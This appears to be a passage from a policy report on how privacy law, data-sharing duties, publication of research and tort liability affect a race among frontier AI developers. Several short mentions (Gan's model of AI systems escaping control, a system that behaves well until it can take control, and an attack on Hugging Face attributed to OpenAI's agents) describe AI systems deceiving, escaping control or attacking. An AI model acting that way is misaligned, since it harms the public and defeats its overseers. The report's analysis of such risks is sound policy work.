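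Small websites may have suffered more. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 6,387 websites and estimated that the law reduced weekly visits by about 5 percent after three months and 10 percent after 18. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites and sites that people visit for pleasure, while nearly a quarter of sites gained visits. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, cites Adobe data showing a 12 percent fall in page views and online sales. Some of that fall may not be real, because visitors who refuse tracking may still use a site without being counted.

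Investors also seem to have pulled back at first. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018, when the law took effect. European technology companies afterward closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week relative to American companies, and their average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. These results cover only the law's first few months. The comparison is also reliable only if investment in the two places would otherwise have moved together, because a boom in the United States could look like a slump in Europe.

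Together, these studies make it plausible that privacy rules hurt small companies in the short run. They are weak evidence about the AI race, because a website that loses visitors has little in common with a developer that trains frontier models.

### Europe's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One new article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data for AI. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first opposed the article in a draft from April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

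The governments then changed their minds, and on October 21 the Council agreed on a negotiating position that includes the article under a new number, 88 bis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Under this position, people would keep their right to object. The Council also wants extra safeguards for sensitive data used in AI training, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

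The Council decided not to change the definition of personal data, but it would add a provision on data from which a company has removed direct identifiers such as names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could count as personal for a company that can identify the people in it, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to do so.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much Article 88 bis would change. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that developers already often rely on legitimate interest, and that the article would settle a disputed legal question in their favor. On this reading, it would save developers legal work and lower the risk of an order to delete a model, without giving them much new data. Schrems's organization, noyb, thinks the article would presume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever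 AI is involved. According to *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (The Paypers, 2026), noyb also argues that most European companies lack the data and money to benefit.

None of this was law in November 2026. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It will then have to agree on a text with the Council and the Commission. Schrems has said he may challenge an extreme version in court.

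### Training with less personal data

Developers increasingly use *synthetic data*, which is data generated by an AI system, such as invented exercises with worked solutions. A developer that can generate good exercises has less need for people's posts and messages. Synthetic data can still fall under the GDPR if the system that produces it repeats personal details from its training data. Developers can also replace the names and addresses in real text with invented ones, a safeguard the EDPB suggests.

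Training by trial and reward, or *reinforcement learning*, needs even less personal data. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check many answers. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model this way without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. When Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over privacy concerns that same month, the company lost its Italian users, but its training method did not depend on them.

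DeepSeek began with a model already trained on a large amount of human text, so data limits can still affect the first stage of training. New limits would favor developers that already hold such text. A duty to share data, which the next section examines, would reduce that advantage.

Personal data will probably remain valuable for assistants that manage people's email or do office work, because records of real work show which tasks matter and where the assistant goes wrong. Privacy rules could limit the advantage a company gets from having many users of these assistants. The rules have much less effect on AI systems that write software or help build their successors, because those systems depend mainly on computing power, skilled researchers and tasks that a program can check.

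## Duties to share data and research findings

Limits on collecting data can favor companies that already have plenty of it, while a duty to share data makes an early lead worth less. Suppose the first bus company on a street learns from a year of ticket sales when people wait at each stop. It can then plan a better timetable and attract more passengers. If the city council makes it share those figures with a rival company, both can plan equally well.

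In Gan's model, a duty to share data or research findings would reduce κ, which measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. It would have this effect only if a developer's lead comes from something the law can make it share. Competition authorities and some economists disagree about whether user data gives AI companies such a lead.

### The data feedback loop

Search engines are the usual example of a data feedback loop. Suppose thousands of people type "jaguar" into one:

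1. Some click on a page about the car and others on a page about the animal, and the search engine records their choices.
2. The company uses these records to rank its results better.
3. Better results attract new users and give existing ones less reason to leave.
4. The new users search and click too, so the company has more records to learn from.

A small search engine also sees many common searches, but it may never see a rare one, so it tends to be weakest there.

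An *access duty* requires the leader to give its rivals some of the records from step 1. The rivals can then use those records to improve their products without having to attract the users first.

*Portability* lets people take their own data to another service. Someone who has used an AI assistant for two years may stay with it because it has learned their preferences. They would lose less by leaving if they could take those preferences with them. Portability weakens step 3, but it gives a rival data only from people who switch, whereas an access duty also covers people who stay.

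*Interoperability* means that products from different companies work together. If a phone lets its users call up any assistant by voice, the phone's maker cannot reserve them and the data they produce for its own assistant.

### Halving the first-mover advantage

In Gan's baseline, the hurdle for waiting another month is 8.3 percent, of which the contest makes up 7.5 percentage points and the other parts 0.75. A law that halved κ would also halve the contest part, lowering the hurdle to 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.5 percent. A one-year head start would then multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

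Gan calculates that developers would slow down by more than this might suggest, cutting capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power and lengthening the race from 18 months to 29. In his calibration, a month of delay removes more than 4.5 percent of the hazard until research has fallen to that level. If κ doubled instead, perhaps because a data feedback loop had grown stronger, developers would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in under 15 months.

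A duty to share could also bring more developers into the race. If it halved κ but helped a fourth developer catch up with the other three, the formula would give a hurdle of about 5.8 percent. This is still well below the old level of 8.3 percent, and it would take seven developers to bring the hurdle back up to that level. But the danger could return to its old level with fewer than seven, because more developers means more systems that can go wrong.

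No study has measured how much any real data rule changes κ, so the halving is only an illustration. In Gan's less dangerous case, κ is already so small that halving it would lower the hurdle only from 1.7 to about 1.2 percent.

### Whether user data still gives a lead

In the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, officials argue that Alphabet's Google has long had more than 90 percent of the European search market and uses its data to strengthen that position. They worry that the advantage will extend to Google's chatbots. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether Google gives itself privileged access to publishers' content and YouTube videos, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

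Google's market share is weak evidence for a data feedback loop, because an American court found that Google had protected its position with exclusive contracts. Those contracts may have brought in the users who supplied its data. Without the contracts, a better search engine might have overtaken Google despite having less data.

Critics doubt that the loop is strong. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, found little empirical research that supports it. They cite a theoretical paper in which Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright conclude that the effect can be large or small depending on the market. Manne and Auer also point out that OpenAI, a start-up, built the most successful chatbot even though Google, Meta and Amazon had far more user data.

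Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, add that developers can buy data, collect it from the web or generate it. People don't generally choose a chatbot because their friends use it, as they might choose a social network. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that surpassed it.

These examples show that a newcomer could build a good model without much user data. They are less informative about today's products, because early chatbots learned mainly from public text, whereas developers can now learn from many users' requests and corrections.

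The same article reports that ChatGPT still had 59.5 percent of the chatbot market in January 2025, after all those rivals had passed GPT-4. This complicates the article's argument, because OpenAI seems to have gained something by arriving first. But the reason may be habit or a familiar name, and if so, making OpenAI share data would do little to reduce its lead.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. According to Alberto, Anthropic and OpenAI led in September 2026, although neither owns a large social network or an established search engine like Google's. This counts against the idea that the company with the most user data builds the most capable model.

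Yet Google and its rivals seem to think search data is valuable. Google claims that the European case is driven "at least in part by OpenAI", which it accuses of trying to harvest its data, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google May Have To Share Search Data With Rivals*. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, reports that Google warned in January 2026 that sharing would devastate its ability to compete in AI. Google has an obvious interest in exaggerating the harm, but it would be odd for either company to fight this hard over data it considered worthless.

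Search data probably helps an assistant find current information and understand unusual questions, but there is much less reason to think it determines who will be first to automate AI research.

### What Europe requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets rival search engines ask Google for data about what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google had to comply from March 2024, but its first offer attracted almost no buyers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google released the data once a quarter, when it was on average four and a half months old. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this threshold removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique searches, so the dataset omitted most of the data that small rivals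 lack.

On July 16, 2026, the Commission told Google in detail how to comply. Google may hold back data for as little as seven days and must offer each recipient up to five years of access, at a price that generally reflects the cost of sharing. Companies whose chatbots search the web can also apply for access. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must either have offered search there for two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment.

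However, recipients may not use Google's data to train general-purpose AI models, though they may use it to improve how a chatbot searches the web. This restriction makes the duty much less useful for slowing an AI race. The duty might weaken Google's lead in search and in assistants that depend on search, but it would not reduce the value of a lead in AI research.

A second decision opens Android, Google's phone operating system, to rival assistants. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will be able to activate their preferred assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in chat apps. About 60 percent of EU users have an Android device. The decision could reduce κ for assistants more than the search data does, because a later rival with a better product could still reach those users.

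Google has challenged both decisions in the EU's second-highest court (Hindustan Times, *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*, 2026). Even if Google loses, rivals will have waited almost three years after the duty began for a useful version of the search data. The Digital Markets Act also applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and it normally presumes that a company qualifies only after it has had a very large number of users for three years, twice the length of the race in Gan's model.

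The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously and free of charge. The services the Commission designated under the act in 2023 include Google Search, YouTube and Android, but not Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, mainly covers data from connected products, such as cars and household appliances. For example, a car owner can have the car's data sent to an independent repair shop. The shop may not use the data to develop a competing car, and platforms designated under the Digital Markets Act cannot receive data this way. The Data Act may help newcomers build specialized AI services for machines, but it covers little of the data used to train frontier models.

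### What the American order requires

In the American search case, the court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its search index (its catalog of web pages) and some data on how people use its results. Judge Mehta excluded advertising data (Fortune, 2025) because the government had not shown that sharing it would increase competition in search advertising.

A competitor qualifies to receive the data if it protects the data, accepts regular audits, poses no risk to national security and plans to invest in competing with Google. It must prove every year that it still meets these conditions. The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted Google's argument that, without this yearly requirement, a company might qualify, abandon its plans to compete and keep using the data.

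| Duty | What Google or others must share | Main limits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU decision on search data | Anonymized searches, clicks and rankings | No training of general-purpose models | January 2027 |
| EU decision on Android | Phone functions that rival assistants need | Android devices in the EU only | July 2027 |
| EU portability under the Digital Markets Act | A user's own data, on request | Designated platforms only | March 2024 |
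| EU Data Act | Data from connected products, on the user's request | Not for building a competing product | September 2025 |
| US order on Google Search | Some index data and user data, and search results | No advertising data; six years | Not ready by October 30, 2026 |

Google may be able to delay the American order further. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away. But the government must give Google 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension (MLex, 2026). *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in August a group of academics, advocacy organizations and rivals asked the appeals court to strengthen what they called "relatively modest remedies". They argue that Google could still dominate both search and AI.

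These orders can also have only a limited effect on the AI race because of who is likely to receive the data. OpenAI, which would easily qualify in the United States, is already one of the leading developers. Giving it Google's search data reduces the advantage of an early lead in search, but OpenAI does not have to share its own findings or its users' conversations with anyone. The order may even help a leading AI company stay ahead.

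### Useful data and private data

In July, Google warned that the European decisions on data sharing could undermine "important safeguards for the privacy and security of millions of Europeans", according to Bluewin's *Brussels Puts Pressure on Alphabet*. Google also benefits commercially from keeping the data, but this does not make its privacy objection wrong.

The searches that would help a rival most are often the most likely to reveal who typed them. For example, a search that combines a rare illness with the name of a village could help a rival answer unusual questions, but it could also identify the user. A common search, such as one for the weather in Paris, identifies nobody but is of almost no use to a rival. Google's first method protected privacy by removing nearly all rare searches, which is why so few companies wanted the data.

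The Commission's compromise requires Google to remove names, device addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches together. Google must also delete searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as passwords and street addresses. It must make the remaining details vague enough that at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language. The Commission says 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

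Contracts add further protection by requiring recipients to keep the data separate from their other data, not try to identify anyone, and pass an independent audit before receiving any data. No rival has used the full dataset yet, so nobody knows how well these protections will work. Each additional recipient is another company that could lose or misuse the data.

Portability causes less conflict because people choose to move their own data, although an email or chat history also contains other people's messages. Interoperability causes a different problem, because an assistant that can act inside a phone's apps may see private information there. The phone therefore needs safeguards against careless or dishonest assistants.

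### If every finding were public

A developer can gain an early lead from user data, but also by discovering a better way to train models and keeping it secret. Gan considers an extreme case in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, so they all work from the same state of the art. He calls this open source, although the term usually means publishing a program's code.

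In this case no developer can get ahead. If A makes a discovery, B and C get it immediately. Each developer's chance of winning the prize therefore stays at one third, however hard it works.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. In the earlier example of three developers, if only A waited a month, the hazard fell by 1 percent but A lost 2.75 percent, so A did not wait.

Suppose that all findings are public and A cuts its research by the same amount. Since A contributes a third of the shared research, everyone finishes a third of a month later. The hazard still falls by 1 percent, but A loses only a third of the 0.25 percent to discounting, or about 0.08 percent. A therefore slows down, and so do B and C. The hurdle for a full month's delay falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

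In Gan's calibration, full publication cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research to 0.06 percent, even with no legal limit on how fast developers can move. If the contest disappeared but developers kept separate frontiers, they would still spend 0.33 percent on capability research. Publishing only safety findings would not reduce capability research in this way, because a developer could still get ahead by keeping its capability research secret.

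In practice, publication would be slower and less complete. If developers published their findings three months late, one developer could be up to three months ahead of its rivals. With Gan's baseline κ, a three-month lead would raise its chance of winning from 33 to about 38 percent, so a short delay in publication restores only part of the contest.

Secret research is a greater problem. A developer that reads its rivals' findings but hides its own knows everything they know and more, so each gains by cheating while the others publish. An inspector could more easily check how much computing power a developer uses than whether it has disclosed its best idea. A duty to publish might therefore be harder to enforce than a limit on the speed of development, even though no such limit would be needed if everyone obeyed the duty.

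Publishing findings also does not give developers equal computing power. A developer with twice its rival's computing power can apply a published method sooner or on a larger scale. The race would then continue as a competition to buy computing power, unless developers also shared the models they trained.

Publishing the models themselves creates another risk. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot take the copies back. Gan's result does not cover this risk, because the catastrophe in his model comes from AI systems that escape control, not from people who use them to attack others. A developer could publish a training method without releasing a model, but the method can also help an attacker who has enough computing power.

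Publication might also leave companies with too little reason to invest, because a developer that paid for a discovery would get no more from it than a rival that paid nothing. Abbott and Marar similarly argue that sharing data would discourage companies from improving their platforms and AI models.

If the aim is to slow a dangerous race, weaker investment in capability research is an intended effect, but it also delays useful discoveries, perhaps by years. Gan's model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Progress might slow even more than he calculates if investors stopped paying for new data centers because nobody could profit from a lead.

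Finally, published findings reach developers abroad. The European and American search orders can exclude companies that pose a security risk, but anyone can read a public paper. If foreign developers published nothing in return, they could combine everyone else's findings with their own and take the lead. Gan notes that developers could share findings only with others in the same country, but the government would then have to control foreign access. Each developer would hold all the others' findings, so a spy could get them all by breaking into just one.

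## Liability for harm

Competition law and duties to share data mostly change how much a developer gains by being early, while liability changes how much it may have to pay for harm caused by its speed. A bus company that has to compensate everyone its buses injure has a reason to slow down whatever its rival does, and the city council doesn't need to work out which speed is safe.

The legal scholar Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this is the best way to deal with frontier AI, because it acts directly on the risks that developers create for other people. *Tort law* is the law under which people sue for harm. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. The case for liability depends on four claims:

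1. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will count that harm when it decides how fast to go.
2. Courts can establish that its system caused the harm.
3. The developer will be able to pay.
4. It believes in the threat of payment early enough for the threat to affect its choices.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI the same way.

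The choice between the two rules matters in a race. If every developer tests its models for a month and one model then causes an accident, its developer can answer a negligence claim by arguing that it was as careful as its rivals. Courts can reject this defense. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry lacked them too. But a judge who thought the developer should have waited three more months would need some estimate of how much danger the wait would have removed, which nobody can measure.

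Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so it has to decide for itself whether delaying release is worthwhile. Negligence rules mainly discourage carelessness, while strict liability can also discourage speed.

### Proving the cause

The best-known American injury suits against AI companies each concern one person and one chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been using a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in California, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility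 and argues that he misused the product.

Lawyers on both sides of these cases have records of what the chatbot wrote, but they still disagree about its effect. A large attack could be harder to trace. The attacker might have used several models and some public information, and the victims would have to show that the attack would not have happened without a particular developer's system. If anyone can download the model, its developer may have no record of how the attacker used it.

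If courts can identify the cause only half the time, a developer will expect to pay only $5 billion for $10 billion of harm. A court could correct this by doubling the payment in the cases that victims can prove. This is one traditional argument for *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation to punish and deter.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of accidents to show that, under strict liability, a company with assets worth less than the harm it might cause takes too little care.

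Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution that cuts the chance to 1 percent would save society 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $500 million a year. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, the developer will leave it out.

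As Noema points out, once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, further harm doesn't affect its finances. The developer in the example therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one.

Negligence can work better than strict liability here. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident. Taking the precaution therefore eliminates the developer's entire expected payment of $1 billion (2 percent of $50 billion), so the developer would spend up to that amount on it. That is twice as much as under strict liability, but still far less than the $5 billion the precaution is worth. Which rule leads to more care depends on the type of precaution. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability does if precautions cost money, and negligence does if the burden is non-monetary.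 A legislature may therefore have to choose between the rule that discourages speed and the one that works better on a company that cannot pay.

A developer's owners could lose more than the company's cash, because a ruinous judgment would also wipe out the value of their shares. However, that value depends on future profits from AI, which a catastrophe could also destroy. Companies can also structure themselves so that the dangerous part of the business owns very little. In 1990, as soon as it became clear that a new American law would effectively remove the limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and oil owners began looking for ways to reduce their potential losses.

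Developers can pay for smaller harms. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that expects to pay this much for a harm has good reason to avoid causing it. Shavell's problem, that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, arises with harms many times larger, which are the ones that matter most in the debate about racing.

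### Whether the threat arrives in time

Garcia's case took 15 months from filing to settlement, almost as long as the whole race in Gan's model. Liability can still deter a developer when payment comes late, because the developer only has to expect to pay. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, a payment due in five years counts about 86 percent as much as the same payment today.

Liability is a weaker deterrent if an AI developer doubts that it will ever pay damages. It may expect to be bankrupt by then, or so rich from winning the race that no judgment matters. It may also hope that a government that wants it to win will change the law. A developer with any of these expectations could ignore a threat of liability that would restrain a chemical company.

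### The part of the race that liability leaves

Even if all four claims hold, developers still have a reason to race. In Gan's model, a developer that fully counts the danger from its own systems has a hurdle of 2.75 percent a month, because it is still competing with other developers. That is 11 times the hurdle of 0.25 percent under a common rule. Each developer would put 3.1 percent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 0.06 percent under the common rule.

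Liability for harm to the public could lower the hurdle further. By a rough extension of Gan's formula, the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent if the public stood to lose ten times as much as all the developers together and each developer counted the public's losses too. But the catastrophe in the model destroys every developer's future profits, so a court could collect little from the developer that caused it.

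*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the same problem by modelling when developers launch a product. Two developers each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each can launch it or hold it back for testing. An unsafe product causes harm as soon as it is on the market, and its developer then withdraws it. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. A developer that launches first with a safe product keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, partly because of the data feedback loop.

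The paper also gives a formula for the right level of liability. If the developer's profit is 1, the benefit to consumers is *C* and the harm to society is *D*, the developer should pay *D*/(1 + *C*). For example, if a safe product brings the developer 100 and its customers another 100, while an unsafe one does 2,000 of harm, the developer should pay 1,000, half the harm, because it receives half the benefit. If it had to pay all 2,000, it would hold back some products that are worth launching.

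These numbers also show why the right liability may not be enough. Assume that the chance of an unsafe technology is 10 percent, that the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, and that testing finds every danger. The first developer to launch keeps 75 percent of the market. An early launch then brings in 90 percent of 100 and costs 10 percent of 1,000, an expected loss of 10 in the first period. The developers would do best together by waiting. Their expected profits over both periods, with A's first, are:

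| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 45, 45 | 22.5, 57.5 |
| **A launches early** | 57.5, 22.5 | 40, 40 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Liability has made waiting the best choice for the two developers as a group, and society would also prefer them to wait, but neither will wait alone, so each ends up with 40 instead of 45.

The race stops if the advantage of being first is small enough. In this example, waiting is always better when the first developer keeps less than about 56 percent of the market. Between 56 and 61 percent, each will wait if it expects the other to wait, as in a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call an early launch in this range a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Above 61 percent, both launch early.

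Heavier liability would also stop this race. If the payment rose above 1,350, each developer would wait even if the first to launch got a 75 percent share. This has no downside in the example, because perfect testing lets every safe product through later. With poorer tests, a developer facing such a large payment might never launch a product that is probably safe. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend setting liability by the formula and reducing the advantage of being first, for instance through public support for AI models that anyone can download.

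They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Similar systems make this race worse because they are more likely to both turn out safe. An early lead is most valuable in that case, because both developers are selling in the second period. If governments can do little about any of this, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules on risky launches, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

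### When developers wait too long

Competition can also produce too few early launches. If two developers have similar technologies and testing reveals little, one can wait for the other to launch, watch what happens to the other's customers, and then decide whether its own product is safe. The two might earn more in total if both launched and learned from the results, but each prefers the other to take the risk.

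Choi and colleagues map these outcomes for a case in which the developer's liability equals one period's profit. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises from 50 percent, developers first launch too early, if the first-mover advantage is large enough, and then too late. Above about 73 percent, no developer launches in the first period, which also maximizes their joint profit.

A legislature should be careful about using this result to justify faster launches of the most capable models. The result compares developers' behavior with what would maximize their combined earnings, and it assumes that an unsafe product can be withdrawn before it does further harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is very large and both periods count equally, society does best if neither developer launches early.

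The model also covers only product launches, so liability could delay sales while research inside the company continued at the same speed.

### Insurance

If a developer would be unable to pay for a catastrophe, the law can require it to pay beforehand or prove that somebody else will pay. One way is to require insurance or a minimum amount of assets. An insurer that covered the whole $500 billion in the earlier example would have to charge at least 2 percent of it, or $10 billion a year. If the developer took the precaution, the insurer could lower the price to $5 billion a year, saving the developer as much as the precaution is worth to society.

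Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve a company's incentives to be careful when insurers can observe how careful it is, and to weaken those incentives when insurers can't. A developer that pays the same premium however careful it is has little reason to be careful, since the insurer will pay for an accident. An insurer can check whether a data center has sprinklers, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a new training method has made a model less likely to escape control.

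Insurers may also refuse to sell enough cover. According to Noema, the damages from an AI system that killed a million people would exceed any plausible policy. The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by sharing the risk. Each power plant must buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar pool for AI could make developers want to inspect one another, but it would hold only a small part of $500 billion.

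Shavell warns that these requirements can also drive out companies that have few assets but do worthwhile work. In most of Gan's calculations, losing a developer would slow the race, so the reduced competition could improve safety.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Because nobody could compensate the victims of the worst catastrophes, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay part of the compensation in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, a court would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the harm it did. An event like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might lead to such damages if a court found that it could have been far worse. A talk described on the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as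 a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* page adds strict liability to Weil's plan, along with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

For example, a system might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe and a 50 percent chance of a near miss. If a court charged $10 billion for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay $5 billion a year, which is the expected cost of the catastrophe. A developer with $50 billion could afford this. But if the chance of a near miss were only 5 percent, the charge would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. For a developer with $50 billion, the method works fully only if near misses are at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe.

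Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control might cause no such incidents first.

The same precautions would also need to prevent both the small accidents and the catastrophe. A developer that learned to prevent only the small accidents would avoid the charges and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses that others could learn from.

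American law would have to change before courts could, for example, award $10 billion in punitive damages for a near miss that did $10 million of harm. That award would be a thousand times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

### Taxes and minimum standards

A tax on dangerous launches would charge developers up front for the expected harm, so they could not escape payment by going bankrupt later. The tax would not depend on near misses, but the government would have to estimate the danger in advance. Liability after an accident avoids that difficulty because a court can look at the harm that occurred, although the developer would be unable to pay for the largest harms.

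Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares a tax with other rules in a model of two firms whose products become safer the longer they work on them. In a numerical example, competition makes both firms release at time 0.38, but the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays the release only to 0.78 but closes 54 percent of the gap in social welfare, because the earliest months of extra work remove the most harm. The rest of the gap remains because each firm still wants to release before the other.

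A minimum safety standard closes the whole gap in this model, with or without the tax, because neither firm can release a product that falls short of it. However, the regulator must set the standard at the right level, and the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly. Choi and colleagues cite research by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, which finds that an ordinary tax does not lead to the best outcome because a regulator cannot observe how dangerous developers believe their systems are.

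Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can make products less safe. If competing developers may not change their models while officials review them, they will submit them earlier to get a place in the queue. The effect disappears if they can keep improving their models during the wait. The paper is a preliminary draft that had not passed peer review, and its numbers are only illustrative. Still, it gives legislatures a reason to require a level of safety, not just a delay.

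### Rewards for careful developers

Penalties can be too strict as well as too weak. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race much like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Developers that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains.

When the prize is large and skipping safety work makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the formulas give three ranges of risk. Above a 78 percent chance of disaster, developers tend to choose safety without any penalty. Between 33 and 78 percent, they tend to skip safety work, although they would be better off as a group if they didn't. Below 33 percent, the group gains from skipping it. A penalty helps in the middle range, but in the lowest range it only slows down useful innovation.

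Han and colleagues find that rewards can avoid this mistake. In their model, careful developers reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, and punish careless ones by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Rewarding and punishing both slow the careful developers somewhat. In several of the cases studied, rewards kept development safe and made it faster.

Helping careful developers move faster is an advantage only if speed is harmless. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so faster development does not harm anyone else. If much of the danger falls on the public and safety research needs time to catch up, a reward that speeds up development could increase that danger. A government could reduce this risk by paying for safety work that does not help developers build more capable AI systems.

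### The law in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and states that software, including AI, is a product. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The directive helps victims most with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult, the court can presume either one, provided the victim shows it is likely. The directive also stops countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for identical products, as the old rules allowed.

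It does less about the other weaknesses of liability. Companies do not have to carry insurance, so a small developer may still be unable to pay damages. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so businesses cannot use it to recover their losses. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has chosen to remove this defense. This defense could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because the dangers that most worry researchers include some that nobody yet knows how to detect.

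A directive takes effect through national laws, which governments must pass by the same date in December. If a country is late, its residents generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Products that were already on the market stay under the old rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national negligence rules, including over harms such as discrimination that product liability does not cover. Courts could have presumed in some cases that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People with such claims must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country.

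### California's audit laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with rules on their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, the audits are voluntary, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which adds that one of the two laws allows an audit to help reduce a developer's legal liability for harm.

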